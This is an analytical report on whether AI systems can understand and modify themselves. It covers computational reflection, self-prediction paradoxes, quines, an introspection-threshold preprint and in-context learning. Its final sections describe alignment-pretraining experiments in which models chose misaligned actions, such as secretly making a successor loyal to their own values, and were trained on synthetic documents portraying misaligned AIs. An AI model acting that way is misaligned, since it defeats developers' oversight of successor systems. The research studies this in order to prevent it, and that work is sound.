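The program now holds a copy of its own text in a variable, as it would any other data. The interpreter is still carrying out the same instructions, so reading the code has not changed the running program. The program might go on to something closer to understanding, such as working out which of its functions call which others, but the resulting list is also just data and doesn't change the instructions either. Even if the program overwrites its file with a better version, the running copy normally continues with the old instructions until someone restarts it.

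A language model falls somewhere between the two. Suppose the billing agent's model reads its developer's specification, which gives the number of layers, the number of weights and the longest text the model can take in. Once the specification is in the context, the network computes many intermediate numbers from it, and the running program keeps them in memory to use when processing later tokens. This is a physical change, but the weights and the running program don't change, and the program can discard the intermediate numbers when the session ends.

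The agent may still behave differently after reading. Having learned how much text it can take in, it might start splitting long log files into pieces. If it saves that lesson in a note, the change is weak self-modification. (How strongly such information affects real models is a question for experiments, which come later.)

If the developer instead trained the model on its own specification, the weights would change, but the number of layers and the rule for adjusting the weights would stay the same. The developer, not the model, would also be making the change.

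### From a change of state to a change of architecture

The argument trades on an ambiguity in the phrase "the system changes". Let a stand for a system's architecture and s for the contents that it updates as it runs. When an input x arrives, the system follows some rule

s ← F(s, x; a)

The architecture determines how the rule works, but the rule changes only s. Now let x be a perfect description of a. The system reads it and s changes, so the pair (s, a) is different from before, and it is true that the system has changed. The argument then treats this change in the pair as a change in a. That would follow only if the system also had a second rule,

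a ← G(a, s, x)

by which the things it takes in alter its architecture. The Python program has no such rule when it merely reads its file, and neither does a language model with frozen weights.

The inference from "some state changes" to "the architecture changes" holds when a system stores what it learns in its own mechanism. A brain meets this condition if its fine wiring counts as architecture. One of Schmidhuber's networks, which can change their own learning rule, would also meet it if reading about itself triggered such a change. A network that keeps training on everything it reads is a borderline case, because its weights change, and with them how it processes input, but its architecture in the sense used here stays fixed.

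Even in these systems, self-study may have no special effect. G responds to any input, so a cookbook may change the architecture as much as a wiring diagram does. Self-study would be special only if a description of the system changed the system because of the description's content. Computer scientists found in the 1980s that they could build such machines, but only through deliberate engineering.

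### Reading oneself and altering oneself

Programmers distinguish between a program that reads itself and one that alters itself. LibreTexts' *Reflection*, a textbook chapter, defines introspection as the ability to examine the structures that make up a running program, such as its objects, classes and methods. Intercession is the ability to modify those structures and thereby change what the program does. (Outside programming, introspection usually has a narrower meaning: a report about an inner state that the state itself causes.) Python allows both:

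```
class Invoice:
    def tax(self): return 19

bill = Invoice()
hasattr(bill, "tax")             # introspection: gives True
Invoice.tax = lambda self: 20    # intercession
bill.tax()                       # now gives 20
```

The call to `hasattr` checks whether the bill has a tax method without changing the method. The assignment to `Invoice.tax` replaces that method while the program runs, so calling it on an existing bill now returns a different result.

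A language can offer introspection with little or no intercession, which is why LibreTexts describes Java as introspective and not reflective. In its entry *introspection* (2010), the computing dictionary FOLDOC gives the example of Lisp's `symbol-function`, which takes the name of a function and returns its definition. Calling `symbol-function` does not change that definition.

A system's description of itself can change the system only if the two are causally connected. Pattie Maes, in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), explained this with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position as numbers. The numbers and the arm are causally connected if pushing the arm changes the numbers and changing the numbers moves the arm. Maes called a system reflective if it has this kind of connection to itself. She defined reflection as computation about one's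 own computation, "and by that possibly affecting" it, which allows for self-study that has no effect.

In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) explained why a system's model of itself doesn't automatically change how it behaves. Any general-purpose computer can run a model of any other, including itself, but even an accurate model has no effect on the underlying machine unless the two are connected. Smith gave the example of capsizing in a canoe and working out afterwards that he should lean downstream when leaving an eddy. The reflection would be worthless if he went on to capsize in the same way, and equally futile if he couldn't remember what he was doing just before he fell in. Reflection therefore has to draw on information about what the system was doing and be able to affect what it does next.

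Computer science had long had a self-description that lacked this connection, the meta-circular interpreter, which runs programs written in the same language as itself. It spells out how the language works, and programs run through it give the usual results, only more slowly. But according to the section *Procedural Reflection* in a draft manual for Smith's own language, work done by the meta-circular interpreter can't be mixed with work done by the real one underneath. For example, if the real interpreter gives a variable a value, the meta-circular one can't look it up.

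Smith's language, 3-Lisp, joins the two. A 3-Lisp program behaves as if an interpreter written in 3-Lisp were running it, a second interpreter were running the first, and so on without end. Nobody can run an infinite tower of programs, so the implementation creates a new level only when a program needs it, as a programmer who revived the code explains in *3-lisp*. A program reaches the next level through a special kind of function:

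```
(lambda reflect [ARGS ENV CONT] BODY)
```

When a program calls this function, the instructions in BODY run one level up, as part of the interpreter. ARGS contains the expressions the program passed to the function. ENV contains the program's variables and their values, and CONT represents what the interpreter was going to do next.

A program could read itself by using BODY to look up its tax rate variable in ENV, print the value and then continue with CONT. It could alter itself by changing the value in ENV before continuing, or by changing CONT so that a function returns its result somewhere other than the point that called it. The program then has to resume from the altered variables and plan, which the manual treats as the crucial part of the design and the harder part to get right.

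The manual also describes a program that steps up a level, runs the interpreter's ordinary code there and drops back down without editing anything. Nobody could tell it apart from a program that had never reflected, "except perhaps in terms of elapsed time". So in 3-Lisp, editing the self-description changes the system, but a program can read the description and carry on as before.

Smith argued that programmers can't add this connection to a language by writing more programs in that language. It has to be part of the core. With it, a process that decides to assume something actually does so, instead of only building a description of itself assuming it.

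Maes brought the idea to object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that hold data and respond to messages. In her language, 3-KRS, every object has a meta-object that contains the rules for handling it, such as how to print it or how it inherits properties. To watch part of a program run, a programmer temporarily gives it a meta-object that prints information before and after each step while the part does its usual work.

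A meta-object can also change the rules for its object. An object in 3-KRS normally inherits properties from only one type. In Maes's example, Mickey Mouse is both a mouse and a human, so his meta-object contains an inheritance method that searches both types. Every other object keeps the ordinary rule. Before each operation, a fixed interpreter checks whether the meta-object specifies different behavior, and uses the default if it doesn't.

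Most of these languages achieve causal connection by using the self-description to run the system, so the description always matches the system. Maes noted that a description that runs efficiently may be a poor one to reason about. The alternative is a description made of statements about the system, for example that a computation must finish within a certain time. The interpreter then has to work out how to make the statements true, and Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build such a system.

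No part of a language model's network runs from its specification, just as no part of a medical student's brain runs from her lecture notes. If the specification wrongly said the model had 80 layers, the model might repeat the error, but its actual number of layers would stay the same.

### Understanding as a means and a motive

Even if these objections hold, understanding its own architecture can still give a system the means and the reasons to change it. Suppose the billing agent reads in its scaffold's source code that a routine drops the oldest text whenever the context fills up. The agent now knows why it forgets the rounding rule every afternoon and what a better routine would do. If it has permission, it can rewrite the routine, test the new version and restart.

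Reading the file changed the agent's context, but only the rewrite changed its scaffold. The company can prevent the rewrite by denying the agent write permission, and the fault will then remain even though the agent understands it.

Smith gives a general reason to expect understanding to help. When a process reflects, it can inspect and change steps that used to follow one another automatically. This gives it finer control over what it does but makes it somewhat less efficient. Understanding also reduces the number of trials needed. If one random edit in a thousand improves a system and each test takes an hour, finding an improvement takes about 1,000 hours on average. If the system understands itself well enough that one in ten of the edits it proposes works, finding one takes about ten hours.

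These figures are only illustrative, and understanding and change can each occur without the other. A neurologist may know exactly which cells cause her own tremor and be unable to repair them. The small model that Ling and colleagues tested made a useful edit to its weights but described the edit's effect incorrectly. Natural selection redesigned the brain many times with no understanding involved. So this version of the argument is about what self-study makes more likely, and experiments could disprove it.

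### Minds that keep learning

On a bolder version of this view, a mind that keeps learning can't gain understanding without changing. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2023) contains reasoning that could support this claim. The essay is mainly about how hard it would be for people to understand an AI as it grows beyond them, but much of its reasoning applies equally to a mind trying to understand itself.

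He holds that a mind understands something new when it has integrated it well enough to use it. Someone who doesn't know set theory could recognize that set theorists are reasoning, and even write down every word they say, but couldn't check the reasoning or draw conclusions from it. Storing a representation is not enough. If understanding an idea requires making it part of the equipment a mind thinks with, then understanding it changes that equipment.

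Some new ideas affect many old ones at once. In one of Benson-Tilsen's examples, a mind gets into the habit of rejecting contradictory sets of statements, and the statements it accepts then have a different kind of meaning. He compares this to software, where changing a function changes how the code that calls it behaves, even though that code's own lines stay the same.

A mind's understanding of itself is also part of the mind. As the mind grows, there is more of it to understand, so it is unclear whether any self-description can keep up. Benson-Tilsen uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never dock. Smith had used the same image for his reflective programs. Such a program can examine the variables it was relying on, but while doing so it relies on others that it isn't examining.

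Benson-Tilsen's version repairs the faulty premise by using a stricter sense of "understand". In this sense, the medical student who can recite the functions of the hippocampus doesn't yet understand them. She would if the knowledge became part of how she thought, for example by changing how she studied. But if nothing counts as understanding until it changes how a mind works, then understanding changes the mind by definition, and no fact about minds could count against the claim.

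The claim is substantive only if powerful minds need this kind of understanding and can't keep it separate from the rest of their operation. The post *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* asserts roughly this, saying that a highly capable mind has a source of knowledge and that this source "involves deep change". Present language models are some evidence against it, because they can reason at length about a hard problem and keep nothing once the session ends.

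Two things weaken that evidence. Developers and users have good reason to give such systems lasting memory, because an agent that remembers its mistakes is more useful. Training could also produce a network that contains its own way of learning. Benson-Tilsen compares brains with the evolution that produced them. People would go on doing science if natural selection stopped, and such a network might likewise go on learning after its weights were frozen. Language models already learn a little from their context without changing their weights.

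In this version, learning set theory could change a mind as deeply as learning about its own memory could. Self-knowledge is special only because a mind can use it to work out where to make its next change, which is the more modest claim about means and reasons again.

### Do toddlers modify themselves?

Some people reject this line of thought because they don't count learning as self-modification. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, argued over this after Goertzel dismissed the idea that a "toddler-level" AI could be dangerous through self-modification. One retorted, "Toddlers self-modify into people using brains made out of meat!" Another answered that self-modification in AI means understanding the most fundamental architecture of one's own mind and deliberately improving it, not learning or growing. A further comment conceded that the analogy was bad, since toddlers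 grow larger brains in a preset way while they learn particular tasks.

Comparing the toddler with the medical student still shows that deep change and self-knowledge can each occur without the other, as Koch's scheme allows. The toddler's brain goes through large changes in its wiring, although she doesn't know she has a brain. The student knows a good deal about her brain but doesn't change its basic learning rules.

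"Understanding" and "on purpose" are therefore doubtful parts of a definition. One commenter objected that both ideas help in discussing humanlike agents but fit other systems badly. Under the strict definition, an AI that rewrote its own learning rule by trial and error would not have modified itself, even if it improved enormously. This report counts ordinary learning as weak self-modification, so the reply amounts to the claim that learning isn't strong self-modification. That is correct as long as the learning doesn't change the learning mechanism itself.

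The commenters also tried a definition based on access, in which a program learns when it collects data by interacting with something outside it, and modifies itself when it can read and write its own source code. One commenter pointed out that this assumes a sharp line between code and data, which many programs blur, but accepted that a system can learn without modifying itself if it keeps the two separate and its code stays the same. Unlike a brain, which doesn't separate code from data, the billing agent meets that condition as long as its weights are frozen and it can't write to its scaffold.

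## Can a description of oneself stay true once one holds it?

A system can study its architecture without altering it, but holding the result still changes something in the system, and a complete description would have to include that change. Suppose the billing agent's notes file is 1,000 characters long and the agent adds the sentence "This file has 1000 characters." The sentence is 30 characters long, so it becomes false as soon as the agent saves it. If the agent instead writes "This file has 1030 characters." the sentence becomes true when the agent saves it.

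The general problem has the same form. Let D be a description, and let f(D) be the description that would fit the system once it holds D. Then D stays true only if

f(D) = D

Mathematicians call such a D a fixed point of f. Anyone who argues that nothing can fully know itself has to show that f has no fixed point, or that the system could never find or store one.

### The super-scientist's report

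Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain, wanted to show that people could be responsible for their choices even if physics fully explained their brains. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagined a super-scientist who observes a person's brain from outside, writes down its state and gives the person the report. If the report covers the part of the brain that deals with metabolism, the person can believe it without making it false. If it covers breathing, the excitement of reading it may quicken the person's breath, but the scientist can calculate that effect beforehand and write down what the rate will be after reading.

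MacKay thought this remedy failed for the part of the brain that takes in the report, because the scientist would have to describe that part as already in a state that the report had yet to produce. A report that made no such allowance would go out of date when its subject believed it. It could therefore be valid for a scientist who kept it to himself, yet be something that its subject "would be wrong to believe". MacKay called it logically indeterminate for the subject, whether or not physics determined everything in the brain.

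Whether the report stays true depends largely on which moment it describes. A report of the brain's state at noon is still true of noon when the subject reads it a minute later. The scientist could also describe the brain as it will be at two minutes past, after the subject has read the paper and believed it. This is the breathing remedy again, and MacKay's point about the earlier state of the receiving part doesn't rule it out. But the later brain contains some trace of the report, so the report has to describe a brain that contains the report. This requires a fixed point, and MacKay's reasoning doesn't show that there is none.

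MacKay's critics raised versions of this objection. C. Tinker, who defends MacKay, reviews them in an article that the blogger JLS (2011) reproduces in *Grice's "Indeterminacy"*. The philosopher John Thorp imagined a computer that gives a person predictions already adjusted for that person's reaction, and held that in three cases out of four the person could believe the prediction without falsifying it. William Hasker argued that a competent predictor counts telling the subject among the causes, and so would also know whether the subject was going to believe the prediction.

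In Tinker's account, MacKay answered that an adjusted prediction is correct only if the subject believes it. The subject would be right to believe it, but he wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because his disbelief would make it false. He is therefore not obliged to accept any prediction before he has made up his mind.

The notes file shows why this is coherent. If the file has 970 characters, the agent can truthfully add either "This file has 999 characters." or "This file has 1000 characters.", because the second sentence is one character longer. Neither sentence is more correct than the other until the agent saves one. MacKay was defending free choice, so his main point was that there is no obligation to accept one description over the other. But self-knowledge requires only that a system can hold a true description of itself, and on his account it sometimes can.

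In *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (MacKay, 1985), he later applied the same reasoning to conversation. Each party forms a picture of the other's aims, so a complete description of one must include its picture of the other. Therefore, no complete description of their joint future can be true regardless of what they think of it. As before, some descriptions can be true if both parties accept them, such as "we will meet at six".

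After the earlier talk, an audience member asked whether a computer program could reproduce the situation. MacKay replied that a program could reproduce the logic of the situation, but that a computer handles only tokens of beliefs, so the question of truth for the computer would not arise. The notes file example does not depend on belief, because anyone can count the characters and compare the result with the stored number.

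### Popper's self-predicting machine

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine obeying classical physics couldn't answer every question about its own future, even with excellent information about itself. One of his arguments was that to predict its own state, the machine would have to take account of its own predicting, and describing that activity would be further activity it had to describe.

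The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has the same trouble, because he writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. If a machine needs ten steps to simulate one step of itself, then after 1,000 steps it has simulated only its first 100. Its record of those 100 steps is accurate, but it falls further behind as it runs.

Another of Popper's arguments draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. He argued that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to settle a question of this kind about the information it will then hold. But a machine doesn't have to attempt such questions. Engineers could build one that returns an error message whenever it meets such a question, and its response would then be easy to predict.

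Popper's conclusion that even classical physics is indeterministic doesn't follow from either argument, because a separate, faster machine might still predict what the first machine will do. The first argument does show that a machine can't predict its future states before it reaches them by simulating every step, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. For example, a program that runs a clock can work out what the clock will show in an hour without simulating 3,600 ticks.

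### Forecasts that allow for themselves

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, examined whether a public forecast can be right when people react to it. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, and the forecast influences some voters, so that the actual share is

0.2 + 0.5p

If the pollster publishes 0.6, the candidate gets 0.5, and if the pollster publishes 0.5, the candidate gets 0.45. A forecast of 0.4 comes true, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The pollster could find this forecast by solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p, or by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the outcome it would produce. Starting from 0.6, this second method gives 0.5, 0.45, 0.425 and so on, halving the distance from 0.4 each time.

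An accurate forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the forecast p is 0, the outcome can't be below it, and when p is 1, the outcome can't be above it, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. This holds even if voters lean against the forecast. For example, if the outcome is 0.8 − 0.5p, the forecast that comes true is about 0.533.

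The pollster still has to know how voters will react. If the true figure is 0.6 and the pollster assumed 0.5, a forecast of 40% produces a vote of 44%. Even an accurate forecast can change the result, since the candidate might have won 45% if nobody had published one. In the same way, a saved note that the billing agent always checks its rounding might be true only because the agent reads it every morning.

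### An agent that does the opposite

Some reactions aren't continuous. A device with a red lamp and a green lamp could follow this rule:

```
def lamp(prediction):
    return "green" if prediction == "red" else "red"
```

Entering the prediction "red" turns on the green lamp, and entering "green" turns on the red one. Here f swaps the only two candidates, so no adjustment can make either prediction come true.

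Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if a counterpredictive device received predictions from a being that knew the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe. The being should be able to predict everything, yet it can't reveal a correct prediction to the device. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, answers that the puzzle shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it, and that it has no bearing on determinism.

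Syrakos is right about determinism, because the wiring and the input determine which lamp comes on. An observer who keeps the prediction private can also predict which one it will be. At MacKay's talk, Major C. W. Hume described a physiologist who calculates that a stubborn man will choose prunes if told he will choose porridge. The physiologist tells him "porridge", privately predicts prunes, and is correct.

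The device could still store a true description of its own design, such as "this device lights the lamp that the prediction does not name". That sentence stays true whatever anyone enters, because it describes only the architecture a, and a change in the contents s alone can't make it false. The predictions that fail describe the next value of s. Most of what an engineer would want in a self-model describes only a.

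It is sometimes good for a self-description to become false. Suppose the billing agent saves the note "this agent forgets to round tax on each line". If it later reads the note and rounds correctly, the note becomes false, as its user would hope. The version "without a reminder, this agent forgets to round tax on each line" would remain true.

### A program that contains its own text

A complete description of a system seems to face an infinite regress if it is part of that system, because it has to describe itself, then describe that description, and so on. MacKay pictured an instrument for watching one's own brain, and Tinker compares it to a camera pointed at the monitor that displays its picture. The monitor shows a screen within a screen until the image runs out of detail. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, state the obstacle precisely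 by noting that a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, because a part is shorter than the whole.

A program can get round this by using the same piece of text twice. A quine, which takes its name from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. One line of Python is enough:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
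```

The first half stores the text between the outer quotation marks under the name `c`. That text is a template for the whole program, with `%r` marking a gap. The second half, `print(c % c)`, fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. Python adds quotation marks around whatever replaces `%r` and turns the doubled `%%` into a single `%`. The output is therefore `c = `, then the template in quotation marks, then `; print(c % c)`, which together make up the original 41-character line.

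The stored template has only 21 characters. It works as a full description because the program also contains a rule for expanding it and uses it first as instructions, then as material to copy.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann used the same arrangement to design a machine that could reproduce. As Zhang and colleagues recount, the design has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a controller. The tape describes these three machines but not itself. The constructor follows one copy of the tape to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it, so the new machine can reproduce too.

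A program can also do something with its text other than print it. A small change to the quine produces

```
c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))
```

which prints 51, the number of characters in its own source. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is possible in general. His second recursion theorem concerns any computable function f that turns each program text into another program text. For every such f there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

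φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φ_e is what program e computes, and ≃ means that, on every input, both sides give the same output or neither gives any. If f turns a text x into the program "print the length of x", then e prints its own length.

The proof resembles a quine. For any program u, let s(u) be a program that runs u on u's own text, then runs the result as a program. Writing out s(u) is mechanical, so some program v computes f(s(u)) from u. Now let e = s(v). Running e first runs v on v's own text, which produces f(s(v)), which is f(e). Then e runs f(e), so e and f(e) behave alike.

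A quine works because one part of its text determines the rest, but an arbitrary state of a machine has no such redundancy. A machine with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states, while a record that takes up n of those bits has only 2^n possible values. If n is smaller than N, some states must share the same record. The physicist Thomas Breuer proved a related result for measurements in 1995, showing that no observer can distinguish all the states of a system that contains the observer.

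An AI system can usually store a copy of its own design without running into this limit. The billing agent's weights stay the same while it works, so a second copy on the server's disk remains accurate and takes up another 55.6 gigabytes. An exact, continually updated record of everything on the server, including the record itself, would run into the limit.

### Why having the text isn't enough

Kleene's theorem guarantees a fixed point even for the contrary device, but that fixed point never prints a colour. Let f turn any program x into one that runs x, waits for it to print a colour and then prints the other colour. By the theorem, some program e behaves as f(e) does. If e printed "red", f(e) would print "green", and the two would not behave the same way. So e prints nothing and runs a copy of itself, which runs another copy, and so on forever.

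A program's ability to obtain its own text also helps show that no program can solve Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether another program would eventually stop. By Kleene's theorem, one could write a program that obtains its own text, passes it to H and does the opposite of what H outputs. If H outputs "stops", the program runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", the program stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

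A program may therefore have its complete source code and still have no general method for predicting what it will do. It can, however, simulate itself for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues build on a program that obtains its own text and simulates up to T steps of the computation the text describes. The textbook author Nigel Cutland called such programs "introspection". If T is a million, the program can simulate the first million steps but none of the later ones.

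Rice's theorem, a broader result, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether that program's behaviour meets a given standard, unless all programs meet the standard or none do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no program can decide for every possible rewrite of itself whether the rewrite is good enough to count as an improvement.

These theorems cover procedures that must give a correct answer about every program. Particular programs can be easy to analyze; the one-line quine, for example, obviously stops. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a larger machine could predict one by following it until it stopped or repeated a state. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this is seldom practical.

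Arvanitakis (2020), in *Recursion, Evolution and Conscious Self*, suggests a more modest response. A program that keeps a record of its earlier runs can learn how long an answer usually takes and give up after that, much as a person does with a slow web page. It will sometimes abandon a calculation that was about to finish.

### Does self-improvement require a full self-description?

In a July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues use these results to support a proposed "introspection threshold" for AI self-improvement. The idea is similar to von Neumann's suggestion that machines below a certain size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build equals or betters. In the preprint's formal model, a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts out able to recover its own source, simulate it, evaluate the result and revise it. Zhang and colleagues present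 this as a conjecture, but offer a proof of one part under two assumptions.

The first assumption is self-containment, which means that nothing outside the system supplies it with its own source code. The second is directedness, which means that the system itself computes each edit from its current source code and its inputs. Those inputs may include rewards from outside. Random mutations and edits made by someone else don't qualify as directed.

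The proof concerns a system with "complete directed self-modification". Such a system can write any content into any region of its source, leave every other region alone, and still have the same ability afterwards. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let the system make the edit that changes nothing. The result must match its current source symbol for symbol, so a system that can output the result can output its whole source.
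2. The source didn't come from outside, by the first assumption, and the system can't contain a literal copy of itself as a part.
3. The system must therefore store a description of its working parts, together with machinery that expands the description, as a quine does.

The first step assumes that a system edits itself by writing out a complete successor. Computers can also change a value in place. To set one weight to zero, a program needs the weight's address and permission to write there, and it can leave the other weights unchanged without copying them. On such a machine, an edit that changes nothing requires no action and produces no text. The preprint distinguishes updating a program in place from starting a fresh successor, but this part of the proof covers only fresh successors.

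The proof is only about being able to make edits at all. A defender could reply that choosing a good edit requires knowledge of the rest of the system, which may often be true but doesn't affect the proof.

The definition is also too strict, because no program could make every possible edit to itself and keep its abilities. A program that can write anything anywhere can fill its entire source with zeros, after which it can't edit anything. Zhang and colleagues presumably mean to include only edits that leave the editing machinery working, but they would then need to specify those edits in the theorem.

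Zhang and colleagues also prove, in the other direction, that a quine-like self-improver can reach every possible source code. It goes through all possible texts in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it reaches the desired one, just as a counter eventually reaches any whole number. They acknowledge that their results don't guarantee better performance, which depends on how the system chooses and judges its edits.

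The assumption of self-containment matters most for present AI systems, because few of them satisfy it. If an operator gives a model its own weights, or the hardware lets a program read its own code, the theorem no longer applies and the system doesn't need a quine. The Python program that opened its own source file had such outside help, as did the language models that Fan and colleagues and Ling and colleagues allowed to edit weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system with this help is not autonomous, but that depends on what counts as part of the system. If the billing agent includes the server and its disk, the weights file is already inside it.

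Arvanitakis assumes that a program receives its own code as input. His "basic self-editing principle" holds that a program can make any change to itself that an algorithm could make to it from outside. If a program c has code for an algorithm B as its active instruction, one step turns c into B(c). The principle follows almost directly from the assumption, since any algorithm has a program that carries it out. For example, B might output the old program alongside the new one, so that each version contains the full text of its predecessor. This description can't go out of date, because the predecessor no longer changes.

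Zhang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a bare language model could describe itself exactly. They argue that because weights are numerical, any self-description will be approximate, and its errors will compound as the system repeatedly revises itself. But a weights file is a finite string of bits, which a computer can copy without error.

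## What happens when a language model takes in information about itself?

Most of what a language model can report about itself comes from descriptions in its context or from text about AI systems in its training data. Very little comes from inspecting its weights, though some models have had extra training in reporting on their own workings. Unlike training, reading text in the context leaves the stored weights unchanged, but it affects the model's output exactly as a certain change to the weights would.

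### What reading does inside the network

Suppose the billing agent needs its developer's specification in the context to say how long a file it can process. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) worked out which change to a model's weights would have produced the same output without the text in its context.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines the current token with earlier ones and passes a list of numbers to a second layer, which multiplies the list by a weight matrix W. In the simplest case, the context affects the second layer only through that list. Let A(x) be the list for a token x on its own, and A(C, x) the list when a context C comes before it. With the context, the second layer computes W A(C, x). It would get the same result from A(x) if W became W + ΔW, where

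ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row instead of a column, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row.

For a small example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every list as it is. Suppose attention gives (1, 0) without the context and (1, 0.5) with it. The difference is (0, 0.5), and the formula gives

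```
ΔW = [ 0    0 ]
     [ 0.5  0 ]
```

Adding this matrix to W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), just as the context did. It leaves (0, 1) unchanged, because the update acts only along the direction of A(x). Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

The computer never calculates ΔW, and W stays the identity throughout, so the equivalent change disappears when the specification leaves the context. Similarly, a kitchen scale can read 200 grams too high because someone set it wrongly or because a 200-gram bowl is on it, but removing the bowl corrects only the second error.

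The change also differs from token to token. Suppose that for another token attention gives (2, 0) with or without the context. That token needs no change, but the matrix above would turn its list into (2, 1), so no single matrix can replace the context exactly. Dherin and colleagues fit one compromise matrix to as many as 100 tokens at once. With that matrix in place of the context, a one-layer model trained on simple regression problems gave outputs close to those it gave with the context. Saving such a matrix into a weights file would make the imaginary change real.

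The result doesn't depend on the simplifications. Dherin and colleagues extended the formula to stacks of blocks and checked it on a ten-layer transformer, where the outputs with the context matched those with altered weights to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers any token in any block, including blocks with the shortcuts that real models use to carry a layer's input past it. With these shortcuts, the equivalent change also alters some of the constants that the network adds after multiplying.

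We can't conclude much about self-knowledge from the theorem, because it holds for every prompt, whatever the subject. It even holds for a network with random weights, which can't learn anything useful from a prompt. The regression experiments are better evidence that something like learning takes place. In those experiments, the equivalent weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes that ordinary training on the same examples would have made.

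Models also hold claims from a prompt less firmly than claims they have trained on. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to treat statements between special tags as true, which worked better than putting the statements in an ordinary model's prompt. But the model stopped defending the statements when someone argued against them over several turns. Models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact resisted such arguments better.

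### Text about AI in the training data

Training a model on a description changes its weights and might also make it behave more like what the text describes. In *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI*, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals if it is trained to predict a blog post saying that powerful AI systems will probably have them. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

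Turner himself called the idea still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had an interest in the question because it writes scenarios about dangerous AI. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group answered that thousands of stories about good and bad AIs already exist, so one more makes almost no difference. If experiments confirmed the worry, developers could remove such texts from the training data.

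In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove about 9% of the documents, mostly ones that discussed AI or featured sinister machines. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

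Each model answered test questions by choosing between two actions it could take as an AI assistant. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents.

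| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The models in the last two rows were trained on the same kind and amount of extra text, but the stories had opposite endings, so familiarity with AI as a topic can't explain the 42-point gap between them. The aligned stories also worked on questions they hadn't been written to match. The misaligned stories had a much smaller effect, six points on the matching questions and none on the others. The evidence that a model comes to resemble the AIs it reads about is therefore far stronger for good examples than for bad ones.

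Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the model with ordinary text chose it 34% of the time. Strangely, the model with the misaligned stories now did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has already learned to represent bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour.

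Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so there was only one run per condition. The models were much weaker than current commercial ones. They chose between two written options, which shows what they predict an AI assistant would do, but they may act differently with real tools.

### From test questions to actions

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one version on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on as many misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because it might have hidden differences between the versions.

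On the questions that Tice and colleagues used, the three versions came out in the expected order but closer together. That order did not hold on tests less like the documents. One of these tests resampled replies in real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deception. The versions with aligned and misaligned stories had similar results on all but two of the chat tests, and on one of those two the version with misaligned stories behaved better. Both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents. On tasks where the models used tools, the three versions' averages were indistinguishable.

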